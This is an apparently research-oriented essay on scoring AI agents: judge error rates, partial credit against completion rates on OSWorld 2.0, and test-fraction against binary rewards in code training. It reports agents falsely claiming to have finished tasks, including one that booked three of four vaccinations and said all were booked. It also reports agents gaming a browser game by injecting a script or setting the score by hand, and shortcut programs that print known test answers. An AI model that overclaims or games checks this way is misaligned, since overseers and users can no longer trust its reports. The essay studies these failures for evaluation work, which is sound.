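The researchers compared the log-only score with the official results for 4,455 attempts. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. The judge's AUC was 0.689 with the checklist and 0.619 when it gave one overall score. In a direct comparison on the same attempts, the checklist's advantage was 0.056, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.002 to 0.118. The improvement is likely but not certain, and even the checklist often ranks a failed attempt above a successful one.

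Agreement with people was better. Five annotators assessed 96 attempts at 12 tasks without seeing the checklist or the official results. When they preferred one attempt to another, the checklist matched their preference 73.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for the overall score. TICK, an earlier method that also generates checklists, reached 69.1 per cent, so much of the gain may come from using any task-specific checklist. The checklist's correlation with the annotators' progress ratings was only 0.38, but the annotators also agreed only moderately with one another.

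Logs limit what any of these methods can detect. People who read only the logs scored successful attempts 8.86 out of 10 on average and failed ones 7.88. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, the judge abstained on 42.1 per cent of items, and 58 of 74 pairs of successful and failed attempts got the same score. In one pair, both attempts met every item, and only the official tests distinguished them.

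### Why judge errors flatter unfinished work

A judge can credit a criterion by mistake only if the agent hasn't met it, and unfinished work has more unmet criteria. If q is the share of criteria that the agent met, a the share of unmet criteria that the judge wrongly credits, and r the share of met criteria that it wrongly rejects, then

expected score = q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × a.

The table applies this to 100 equally weighted criteria, with a judge that credits 10 per cent of unmet criteria and rejects 5 per cent of met ones.

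| Criteria met | Rightly credited | Wrongly credited | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 19 | 8 | 27% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 5 | 52.5% |
| 90 | 85.5 | 1 | 86.5% |
| 100 | 95 | 0 | 95% |

The less of a task an agent has completed, the more the judge's errors inflate its score. At 20 per cent complete, eight of the 27 credits, or about 30 per cent, are undeserved. At 90 per cent complete, only about 1 per cent are undeserved, and the judge wrongly withholds more credit than it wrongly gives. If a is the share of unfinished items the judge credits and r is the share of finished items it rejects, the two kinds of error cancel out when the completed share of the task is a/(a + r), which is 67 per cent here.

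The errors also shrink the differences between agents. The true gap between the attempts at 20 and 90 per cent is 70 points, but the scores are only 59.5 points apart. If the designer knows both error rates, solving the formula for q gives a correction:

corrected score = (score − a) / (1 − a − r).

This turns 27 per cent back into 20. It works best for averages over many attempts, because a single attempt may have more or fewer errors than expected.

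In practice, a judge's error rates depend on the work it grades. As an agent on PaperBench, o3-mini scored an average of 2.6 per cent, which would be impossible if the grading had wrongly credited 10 per cent of unmet criteria. Submissions without a run script automatically fail the execution and result criteria, and missing code is easy to notice. A judge is more likely to accept work that looks complete but contains an error, so the designer has to measure the judge's error rates on such work.

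### Testing the judge on near-misses

A near-miss is work that narrowly fails a known criterion. For the office task, the designer could take a perfect attempt and remove one invoice from the export, leave a copy of last month's report in its old folder, or change the reason for one late payment. The designer knows the correct verdict because they made the change. *BabelJudge* (2026) also creates test cases for judges by degrading correct trajectories.

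The test should also include the unaltered attempts. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in successful runs at a simulated support desk. One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge saw the same text for these runs as for the correct ones. It flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of the faulty runs, and it flagged the correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the correct runs from the rate on the faulty ones, which gives this judge zero for these faults. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these types and none of the 100 correct runs.

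*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* includes a similar test. For 218 criteria that the judge had marked as met, the researchers replaced the decisive evidence with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed its verdict to unmet or abstained in 78.1 per cent of cases. It still gave credit in about 22 per cent, more than twice the rate in the worked example.

The test set needs many unmet criteria. If it contains only ten and the judge rejects them all, the 95 per cent interval for the judge's rate of wrongful credit still extends to 31 per cent. With 100 unmet criteria and no errors, the upper limit is 3.6 per cent. If most of the work in the set is finished, the judge's overall accuracy may be high even if it often credits unmet criteria.

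A check of the grading model should combine planted faults with real attempts that people have labelled. Peng and colleagues collected 2,458 human verdicts on real attempts, which took about 500 hours of work. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. The best judge on research reports reached 94.7 per cent, while the best on coding trajectories, GPT-5.4, reached 89.4 per cent. The coding trajectories were about seven times as long, and the evidence was often scattered across many steps.

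For GPT-5.4, this means the rates of wrongful credit and wrongful rejection averaged 10.6 per cent. If the two rates were equal, coding work that met 20 per cent of its criteria would score about 26 per cent. An overall figure can also hide weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 83.0 per cent on the coding trajectories, but only 72.1 per cent on criteria about tool use.

The level of agreement between human graders is a realistic target for a model judge. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts who graded the same professional answers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.589, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.605 with the experts. Clearer criteria might reduce the disagreement between the experts, but a better judge would not.

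Agreement between judges is less informative than agreement with people. In *RubricEval* (2026), verdicts were 96.6 per cent accurate when four judges agreed. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right only 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 79.9 per cent for the best single judge. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels increased judges' agreement with one another but not with people. Rather than rewriting the criteria until the judges agree, it is better to use their disagreements to choose which criteria a person should check.

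### Judges misled by claims of completion

A judge can find errors in the files an agent leaves by comparing them with the request. The agent's summary is only a claim about that work, and it may repeat the agent's own mistake, such as believing it archived a report when the command had failed.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how much such claims can mislead a judge by rewriting the reasoning in 800 trajectories of agents using websites, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one example, an agent needed a hotel from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. The judge flagged the mistake when given the original reasoning, but not when given the rewritten version, which included a claim that the website had confirmed the right date.

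The researchers tested nine judges. Invented claims of progress made GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V accept 20 to 30 percentage points more of the failed attempts. More confident wording without new claims generally added five to ten points. Only the wording had changed, so it must have caused the difference. Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect from 27 to 18 points on GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 on o4-mini. Judges that were about equally accurate on the original trajectories differed in how easily the rewritten ones misled them, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this weakness.

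Agents also make false claims without anyone rewriting their words. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service trajectories from τ²-bench, where a program checks the final database. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, the agent ended by claiming it had completed an action. These false claims of success occurred in nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3 per cent in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

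Advani then gave five judges a sample of 295 trajectories and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Advani tested five ways of having the judges read the evidence, including with a checklist and turn by turn. The best AUC for separating false successes from real ones was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed. With the message included, its AUC was 0.58. Giving it the full task specification didn't help further. The judges are now dated, and newer ones may do better.

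The turn-by-turn instruction failed for Advani, although a similar one worked perfectly for Mohammadi. This is probably because Mohammadi planted single faults in a simple scripted setting, while Advani used the varied failures of real agents. A judge that passes a test on planted faults should therefore also be tested on real ones.

The judges were also more likely to mark a failed attempt as complete if the agent claimed success than if it admitted failure. An agent could therefore lose credit for being truthful, which is especially harmful if the score is later used as a training reward.

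Advani also reports a low AUC of 0.54 for judges on AppWorld, but this doesn't show that the judges were misled, because the test compared false successes with admitted failures and included no real successes. A judge that correctly marked every attempt as a failure would have scored about 0.5.

Hiding the agent's closing message from the judge is an easy precaution, but the small improvement in Advani's experiment suggests that it isn't enough. The judge also needs the final files and records, which made a large difference in the tests by Sanayei and colleagues. The closing message is still useful for finding evidence, and some criteria apply to the message itself, such as whether the agent reported its work honestly. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) checks this by giving a judge the agent's report and a program's record of which files the agent had read.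 An agent can pass after reading only some of the files if it says so, but it fails if it claims to have read every file in full and left any unopened.

An agent's claims that it has finished distort partial scores most when little of the work is complete. Suppose these claims raise the share of unmet criteria that a judge credits from 10 to 30 per cent, while the judge still rejects 5 per cent of the met ones. The score of an attempt that meets 90 per cent of the criteria rises by 2 percentage points, from 86.5 to 88.5 per cent, but the score of one that meets 20 per cent rises by 16 points, from 27 to 43 per cent.

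## Reporting partial credit beside the completion rate

The partial score and the completion rate can differ widely for the same attempts. In the June 2026 paper on *OSWORLD 2.0*, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum thinking and permission to take several actions per step. It completed 20.6 per cent of the 108 desktop tasks, but its average partial score was 54.8 per cent. Both figures come from the same checkpoints, about 27 per task.

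### Completion on longer tasks

The paper also groups tasks by how long annotators expected a skilled person to take. The table gives completion rates for four models, not including Opus 4.8.

| Expected time (minutes) | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to under 90 | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
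| 90 to under 137 | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to under 163 | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 to 360 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The downward trend is clear, but the groups are small. GPT-5.5's 4.8 per cent is one task out of 21. For a model that completed none of 17 tasks, the 95 per cent interval for the true completion rate extends to about 20 per cent.

XLANG Lab also writes that partial scores stay high on the longest tasks, but the paper's breakdown by task length covers only completion. Another of its results suggests that partial scores fall as tasks get longer. The average partial score across five models was below 0.3 on 76.3 per cent of tasks that take a person more than two hours, compared with 44.4 per cent of tasks that take under half an hour. That average includes weaker models, so the best agents' partial scores may have fallen less on long tasks.

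### What the gap reveals about individual tasks

Some gap between the two scores is inevitable. Suppose a task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and an agent passes each one independently with probability p. Then

expected partial score = p;

chance of completion = p²⁷.

If p is 0.95, the partial score is 95 per cent and the completion rate is about 25 per cent. If p is 0.548, the chance of completion is about one in 11 million, so the agent would almost certainly finish none of the 108 tasks. Opus 4.8 finished about 22, which would have required a partial score of about 94 per cent if the checkpoints were independent.

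The agent's successes must have been concentrated in certain tasks. Some tasks may suit it better than others, and a single misread instruction can make it fail many checkpoints at once. Tasks also vary in their number of checkpoints, and one with only a few is much easier to complete by chance.

As with The Agent Company's results, the two averages also give the average for the rest:

average on unfinished tasks = (partial score − completion rate) / (1 − completion rate).

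For Opus 4.8, this is (0.548 − 0.206) / (1 − 0.206), or about 43 per cent. But the calculation can't show whether the agent would finish the same 22 tasks every time or has a one-in-five chance of finishing each task. A user could safely delegate some kinds of work in the first case but would have to check everything the agent did in the second. Only repeated attempts at the same tasks can distinguish the two cases.

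Even for a single run, the averages don't show how the scores are spread. For Opus 4.7, the paper's table of outcomes implies that 3 of 107 attempts scored zero, but its main text gives the share as 31 per cent. The attempts that earned some credit but didn't finish averaged about 43 per cent if the table is right, and about 65 per cent if the text is right.

### Choosing the headline

Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, publishes an *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard with both scores. In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 with maximum effort ranked first, completing 44.33 per cent of tasks and earning a partial score of 77.67 per cent. The best completion rate had more than doubled since June, while the best partial score had risen by about 42 per cent. An announcement could truthfully emphasise either that the agent earns more than three quarters of the available credit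 or that it fails to finish more than half of the tasks.

Some of this improvement may come from changes to the benchmark. The same leaderboard has another entry for Opus 5 at maximum effort, with a completion rate of 31.43 per cent and a partial score of 68.31 per cent. The leaderboard doesn't label the releases, but Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) compares the 77.67 figure with a result on the newer OSWorld 2.1, so the higher entry probably comes from that release.

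Other sites lead with different scores. Epoch AI charts the completion rate and keeps the partial score in its downloadable data. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score, because completion rates are too low to separate them well and because OpenAI reported a partial score for GPT-5.6. At launch, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol's partial score, 62.6 per cent, but not its completion rate. Snorkel's own run produced nearly the same partial score and a completion rate of 27.34 per cent. Anthropic reported a partial score of 77.9 per cent and a completion rate of 41.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, although it had modified the tasks and grading.

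A partial score is easy to mistake for a completion rate. In August, Simular announced that its agent, Sai, had achieved a "73% success rate". One chart in the announcement labels this figure a partial score, and another shows a completion rate of 28.25 per cent. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, took the 73 per cent to mean that roughly three quarters of the tasks needed no human intervention. That would be about 79 of the 108 tasks, but Sai completed about 31.

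### Agents that change places

Partial credit and completion rate often produce the same ranking. In Anthropic's results for the August release, which Vellum reproduces, Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5, which leads Fable 5, on both scores. But on the Snorkel leaderboard, several pairs of entries switch order depending on which score is used.

| Agent with the higher partial score | Partial | Complete | Agent with the higher completion rate | Partial | Complete |
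|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6, maximum thinking | 41.5% | 8.3% | Sonnet 4.6, medium thinking | 33.9% | 9.3% |
| Opus 5, extra-high effort | 73.1% | 33.3% | Opus 5, high effort | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| Opus 5, extra-high effort | 73.1% | 33.3% | Muse Spark 1.3, maximum effort | 69.6% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 earned almost the same partial credit, but Opus finished five or six more tasks. GPT-5.5 made up for this with higher partial credit on the tasks it didn't finish, averaging 42 per cent to Opus's 38 per cent. XLANG Lab concludes that the Opus models' advantage over GPT-5.5 is in turning progress into finished tasks.

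That conclusion is plausible, but one run of 108 tasks is weak evidence for it. At these completion rates, the 95 per cent margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. When Opus 4.7 could take only one action per step, it completed 13.9 per cent of tasks, little more than GPT-5.5, but its partial score did not change. The two Sonnet settings differ by only one completed task, so their reversal is little evidence of which is better at finishing. The last two reversals are larger, but the entries may come from different releases.

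### What each score can support

A partial score can distinguish between agents that rarely finish a task. With a limit of 150 steps, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 with medium thinking each completed five tasks, but their partial scores were 20.3 and 14.2 per cent.

Comparing the two scores by type of task can also help locate failures. On tasks that involve keeping track of many items, Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.5 per cent but completed only 11.6 per cent. It averaged about 46 per cent on the unfinished tasks, so it often got partway through. On six tasks where the screen keeps changing, its partial score was 36.1 per cent and its completion rate was 33.3 per cent. It finished two and scored almost nothing on the other four, which suggests an obstacle that blocks the whole task.

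Confirming such a diagnosis requires reading the trajectories, because an agent may fail before it reaches the supposed obstacle or find a way around it. GPT-5.5, for example, passed a browser game by injecting a script that played it. XLANG Lab therefore labelled attempts by whether the agent overcame the obstacle, failed because of it or never really faced it.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) examines failures in more detail by having judges assess over 2,800 subgoals across more than 300 tasks. This can distinguish typing errors from misplaced clicks, which need different fixes. Opus 5 scores 75.7 per cent on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4 per cent on the original OSWorld, which grades only the final result. A process score can therefore be lower than a completion rate, probably because agents sometimes reach the right result without meeting every subgoal.

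Neither kind of partial score measures how much of the work's value the agent delivered. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* task, an agent books a patient's vaccinations. According to Simular, Opus 4.7 made three of the four bookings, claimed that everything was booked and scored 0.4. GPT-5.6 Sol misspelled the patient's first name and scored 0. The attempt that scored 0 may be more useful to the patient, because a clinic might be able to correct the name in a minute, while a patient who trusted Opus's summary could miss a dose.

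In another task, an agent submitted an expense claim that scored 0.76. The claim used the wrong location for daily allowances and lacked some required images. If the finance office rejects it, the traveller has to find and fix these faults before receiving any money. The value of the agent's work depends on how long that takes.

The work may also have to meet a standard that the benchmark doesn't test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two that led its general index of AI capabilities.

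A completion rate estimates how often an agent will finish similar work without help better than a partial-credit score does, but it is more sensitive to grading errors. If each task has 27 checkpoints and the grader has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting each correct one, about 24 per cent of perfect attempts will be marked as failures.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The evaluator had wrongly rejected 10.7 per cent of them, and another 4.7 per cent came from broken tasks. If the same share of Opus 4.8's failures on *OSWORLD 2.0* were wrongful rejections, its true completion rate would be about 29 per cent, but XLANG Lab's reviews may have reduced such errors. Qian's audit covered only failures, so it can't show how many passes were undeserved. Simular describes one undeserved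 pass, in which Opus 4.7 set the browser game's score by hand. An older evaluator accepted this, but the current one gives it zero.

### What to publish with the scores

A benchmark report should give the completion rate and the partial score for the same attempts, and name the release. It should also show how the scores are spread over tasks, preferably with a chart, or at least state how many attempts scored zero, how many earned partial credit and how many finished. If the researchers ran each task several times, they should publish the results for each task so that readers can see whether the agent reliably finishes the same tasks. The report should also give the score of an empty attempt beside the partial score.

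The report should also state how much of the score depends on a judge and which model was the judge. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, judges decide 11.53 points of an agent's average partial score, so their errors can move that average by at most that much, but they can move the completion rate further. When XLANG Lab compared judges with human labels on 20 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 98.5 per cent of checkpoints and GPT-5.4 with medium effort on 93.0 per cent.

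Finally, the report should give the step limit and explain what counts as a step. With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 46.7 per cent and Opus 4.7 had 20.3. With 500 steps, they were almost level, at 49.5 and 49.1 per cent. GPT-5.5 could take several actions in one step while Opus took one at a time, so the lower limit restricted Opus much more. Raising Opus's limit from 300 to 500 steps increased its partial score by about nine points, but Opus finished only one more task.

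## Choosing between test fractions and all-or-nothing rewards in training

A benchmark report can give both the completion rate and the partial score, but a training algorithm usually needs a single number for each attempt. For code, the designer often has to choose between the fraction of tests passed and a binary reward for passing all of them. The fraction lets the algorithm distinguish between programs that fail different numbers of tests, while the binary reward matches the goal of a fully correct program.

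### The case for each reward

The test fraction is meant to relieve the sparse-reward problem, in which every attempt in a group gets the same score. In *VeRPO*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened while training an eight-billion-parameter model on programming problems. Scores were identical in 60 to 70 per cent of groups with a binary reward, but in less than 25 per cent for most of the training with a partial reward based on the tests each program passed.

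The main objection to partial credit is that it also rewards shortcuts. Suppose a problem has 15 tests and its published examples reveal the answers to three of them. A program that only prints those three answers earns 0.2 under a reward based on the test fraction, but nothing under an all-or-nothing reward.

Luo, Tan and colleagues chose a binary reward in 2025 when they trained DeepCoder-14B on 24,000 problems. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a program earned the reward only if it passed all of its problem's 15 hardest tests, judged by input length, within 6 to 12 seconds. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* says this rule keeps the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the problem. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a similar model whose programs earned 1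 for passing every test and −1 for a wrong answer.

DeepCoder's score on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems, rose from 53.0 to 60.6 per cent after training with a binary reward. Such a reward can therefore work well, at least for a model that already solves about half of such problems. The result doesn't show how well the same model would have done if it had been rewarded for the fraction of tests it passed.

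### Comparing the two rewards under the same conditions

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the reward and kept the other training settings fixed. They trained three models of four to seven billion parameters on 3,521 short Python problems and tested them on 403 others. Each run had 768 updates, and for each update the model attempted 64 problems 16 times each.

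The researchers used two algorithms that work without a critic, which is a second model trained to predict the reward. One was GRPO. The other, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

advantage = its reward − mean reward of the other attempts in the group.

The table shows the results on the test problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does.

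| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, test fraction | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, test fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Training on the test fraction did not reliably improve pass@1, and it gave a lower pass@16 in all four comparisons, but the differences are small. In the first comparison, the model trained on the binary reward solved 15 test problems that the other model did not, and the other model solved eight that it did not. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the test fraction didn't help than that it did harm.

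The test fraction sped up early learning in the first of these settings, but the lead disappeared as training went on. The effect was weaker with RLOO, and Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain the difference. This division can turn a small amount of partial credit into a large update. If three attempts score 0 and a fourth scores 0.1, GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of +1.73, while RLOO gives it +0.1.

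The researchers also tried two changes to the partial reward with the first model and GRPO. In one, they sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard by how often three models passed them, and gave the harder tests more weight. This run scored 40.4 per cent on pass@1 and 55.3 per cent on pass@16. In the other, they used the test fraction for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the rest. This run scored 40.6 and 57.8 per cent, almost the same as using the binary reward throughout.

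The difficulty weights imitate a method used for Xiaomi's MiMo model, but key details of that method are not public. Li and colleagues also did not tune the training settings separately for each reward, so a better version of either change may exist.

### Why more varied scores did not help

A test fraction adds little to a binary score if the tests for a problem tend to pass or fail together, because the fraction is then nearly always 0 or 1. Li and colleagues ruled out this explanation by looking at the informative groups, in which at least two attempts had different scores. Three or more different scores appeared in 77.5 per cent of these groups, and 47.2 per cent of the individual scores in them lay between 0 and 1.

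The researchers then tested whether these scores led the model towards correct programs. They took an early version of the model trained on the test fraction and selected 392 problems on which all its attempts had failed. For each problem, they obtained a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. They made one small update to the model based on the failed attempts and measured whether the correct solution became more likely.

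The update barely made the correct solution more likely. When the researchers added a rewritten version of that solution to the group, the same kind of update made the original noticeably more likely with either reward. They also measured the effect of each failed attempt separately and found that, in many groups, some attempts made the correct solution more likely and others less likely, so their effects largely cancelled out.

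For example, one problem asks for a program that replaces each number in a grid with the remainder when the product of all the other numbers is divided by 12,345. A brute-force attempt that divided very large integers passed 84 per cent of the tests before it ran out of time. Another attempt was closer to a correct solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests.

Suppose a GRPO group contains four programs that score 0.84, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.30. The first is the brute-force program, and the last uses the right method but has a small bug. The table shows their advantages, and how these would change if the group also contained a correct program.

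| Program | Test fraction | Advantage from test fraction, original group | Advantage from test fraction, correct program added | Advantage from binary reward, correct program added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.84 | +1.57 | +0.83 | −0.50 |
| Half the tests passed | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Half the tests passed | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Right method, small bug | 0.30 | −1.21 | −1.29 | −0.50 |
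| Correct | 1.00 | – | +1.46 | +2.00 |

In the original group, rewarding the test fraction makes the brute-force program more likely and the nearly correct one less likely. A binary reward gives all four programs an advantage of 0, so it makes none of them more or less likely. Adding a correct program to the group doesn't fully solve the problem with the test fraction, because the brute-force program still has a positive advantage, whereas with the binary reward only the correct program has one.

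To estimate how common such conflicts are, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare the failed attempts with the correct solutions. They counted an attempt as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and needed only a small fix. They counted it as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic that suited the tests, or was too slow.

Of the 392 problems, 318 had both helpful and harmful attempts. In 116 of these (36.5 per cent), the best harmful attempt scored higher than the best helpful one. In 57.4 per cent of all 392 problems, at least one harmful attempt had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage.

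The test fraction still has some value as a guide. In the other 63.5 per cent of the mixed problems, the best helpful attempt scored at least as high as the best harmful one. The estimate of conflicting advantages depends heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.4 as the judge and the same instructions, conflicts appeared in only 23.0 per cent of the problems, and the order was misleading in 28.8 per cent of the mixed problems.

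Comparing everything with one correct solution is also a limitation. The judge could label a program harmful even if it is a step towards another valid solution that uses a different algorithm. An update might also make some other correct program more likely without affecting the one the researchers measured. The pass@1 and pass@16 results don't have this weakness, since they count any program that passes all the tests.

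### Correcting for large numbers of easy tests

Wang and colleagues also found that the test fraction was a poor reward on its own, but they had more success after correcting it. They attribute the poor result to easy tests, which dilute a training reward much as regression tests dilute a benchmark score. CodeContests is a large collection of programming problems, and for 58 per cent of them, more than 90 per cent of the tests were easy before training. A test counted as easy if more than 80 per cent of the model's attempts passed it.

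Their method, VeRPO, first gives each test a difficulty weight based on the current group of attempts:

difficulty weight = exp(−2 × share of programs that pass the test).

VeRPO gives a weight of 0.15 to a test that 95 per cent of programs pass, and 0.67 to one that 20 per cent pass. It then divides each weight by a smoothed count of the tests with similar pass rates, so a hundred easy tests together count for much less than they otherwise would.

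In an example from the paper, a problem has 100 easy tests and ten hard ones, with the pass rates above. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while Program B passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones.

| Reward | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Test fraction | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty weights | 13.50 | 10.85 |
| Weights corrected for number of tests | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Difficulty weights alone still favour A because it passes so many easy tests. After the correction, B scores higher. This may help explain why Li and colleagues gained nothing from difficulty weights, although they calculated theirs differently.

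VeRPO adds the advantage from this partial reward to a separate advantage based on whether the program eventually passes every test. In the main experiments, the model had up to four tries at each problem and saw the test results after each one. The partial reward applied to every try. The table shows success rates on two of the harder benchmarks.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces problems |
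|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 30.50% | 31.61% |
| Test fraction only | 29.64% | 29.41% |
| Difficulty weights only | 30.28% | 35.23% |
| Corrected weights only | 31.14% | 37.62% |
| Binary, with VeRPO's other changes | 30.64% | 34.68% |
| Test fraction plus binary | 32.00% | 35.75% |
| Difficulty weights plus binary | 30.57% | 35.11% |
| Corrected weights plus binary | 33.07% | 40.44% |

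Partial credit accounts for only part of the 8.83-point gain the paper reports on the Codeforces problems. VeRPO also gives a smaller reward when success takes more tries, and it doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. A binary reward with these two changes reaches 34.68 per cent. Adding the test fraction raises this by about one point, and adding the corrected weights raises it by almost six.

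The gain also depends on how many tries the model gets. VeRPO beat the binary reward by an average of 3.12 points when the researchers trained and tested the model with four tries per problem, but by only 1.26 points with one try, the setup Li and colleagues used.

Corrected weights can reduce the credit for a brute-force program if it fails the tests that most other programs fail. But they can't show that a program failing almost every test needs only one small fix, because the reward still depends only on the tests it passes.

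### Rewarding a terminal agent for each check it passes

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, obtained a much larger improvement with partial credit. They trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out long tasks on a Linux command line, such as finding a faulty change among hundreds and repairing it. Each task's verifier reports the result of every check, and the reward is

reward = number of checks passed / 20.

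This reward is not a test fraction, because it divides the number of checks passed by 20 for every task. Passing 10 of 20 checks earns 0.5, while passing two of four earns 0.1. A test fraction would give both attempts 0.5. Yang and colleagues gave harder tasks more checks and tried to make each check represent about the same amount of work, so the first attempt probably accomplished more.

This reward can be higher for unfinished work than for finished work. Completing the median task, which has four checks, earns 0.2, while passing only five of the 20 checks on a longer task earns 0.25. If the verifier's detailed report is missing, the reward becomes binary, and completing the four-check task earns 1. The researchers found detailed reports for 93 per cent of the tasks they sampled beforehand.

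With GRPO, dividing by 20 would have the same effect as dividing by the task's own number of checks. Each group contains attempts at a single task, so the change scales all their rewards by the same factor, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

For *T1*, the choice of divisor matters because the researchers used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) with a critic and made only one attempt at each task per update. The critic predicts the final reward from the trajectory so far. With the settings in *T1*, the advantage at each point is

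advantage = final reward − the critic's prediction at that point.

Suppose the critic predicts a final reward of 0.20 at the start and 0.35 after the agent repairs a program, and the actual reward is 0.30. The actions at the start have an advantage of +0.10, while those just after the repair have −0.05. Training with a critic can thus distinguish useful actions from less useful ones, even though the reward arrives only at the end. GRPO would give every action in the attempt the same advantage.

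The starting model had already gone through supervised training on terminal tasks. Its completion rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks, rose from 49.4 per cent to 56.2 per cent after ten updates and 64.0 per cent after 110. The final figure may be slightly too high because it comes from the best of several checkpoints evaluated on the same benchmark. But the model also improved on a separate set of 100 harder tasks, from 28.3 to 38.0 per cent.

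The reward can encourage long attempts because the agent earns the same credit for passing a check however long it takes. In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew uncontrollably. The researchers tried several ways of adjusting the reward for length, but attempts still grew beyond 50 turns with an additive length penalty. They dropped length adjustments for the final run, in which the average rose from about ten turns to 21 and then levelled off. In one evaluation, though, the finished agent averaged 94.4 turns per task, compared with 31.5 before reinforcement learning.

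The average training reward was also a poor guide to when to stop training. It levelled off after about 50 updates, at roughly seven checks passed per attempt, while the benchmark score kept rising. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent was changing which checks it passed without passing more of them overall.

### Why the binary run in T1 is not a fair comparison

Yang and colleagues' first binary-reward run began with the original model, which completed 43.8 per cent of the benchmark, and reached 47.2 per cent. They write that this run "never exceeded its supervised baseline", but that baseline, at 49.4 per cent, was the starting point for the later run with partial credit.

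| | Binary run | Final run with check counts |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | TMax-15k | T1-15k |
| Starting model | Original, 43.8% | After supervised training, 49.4% |
| Critic at the start | Not trained in advance | Trained in advance |
| Best completion rate | 47.2% | 64.0% |

The two sets of training tasks are different. The verifiers for TMax-15k return only whether the whole task passed, so the researchers couldn't have used check counts on those tasks.

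The binary run also had a much worse critic. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in rewards a critic predicts, and a negative value means that subtracting the critic's predictions makes the advantages noisier. Explained variance was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps in the binary run. In the final run it stayed at or above zero and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the effect of the reward.

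In another run, a model that started from the same supervised version reached 59.9 per cent with check counts and a larger, unfiltered set of tasks. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the final selection of tasks.

The researchers also tried GRPO with the same reward and tasks as in the final run. It completed 51.7 per cent of the benchmark after ten updates and the same share after 20, compared with 56.2 per cent for PPO after ten. This suggests that PPO's critic helped, but the difference is only four tasks out of 89, and the GRPO evaluation covers very little training.

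### Conditions that could explain the disagreement

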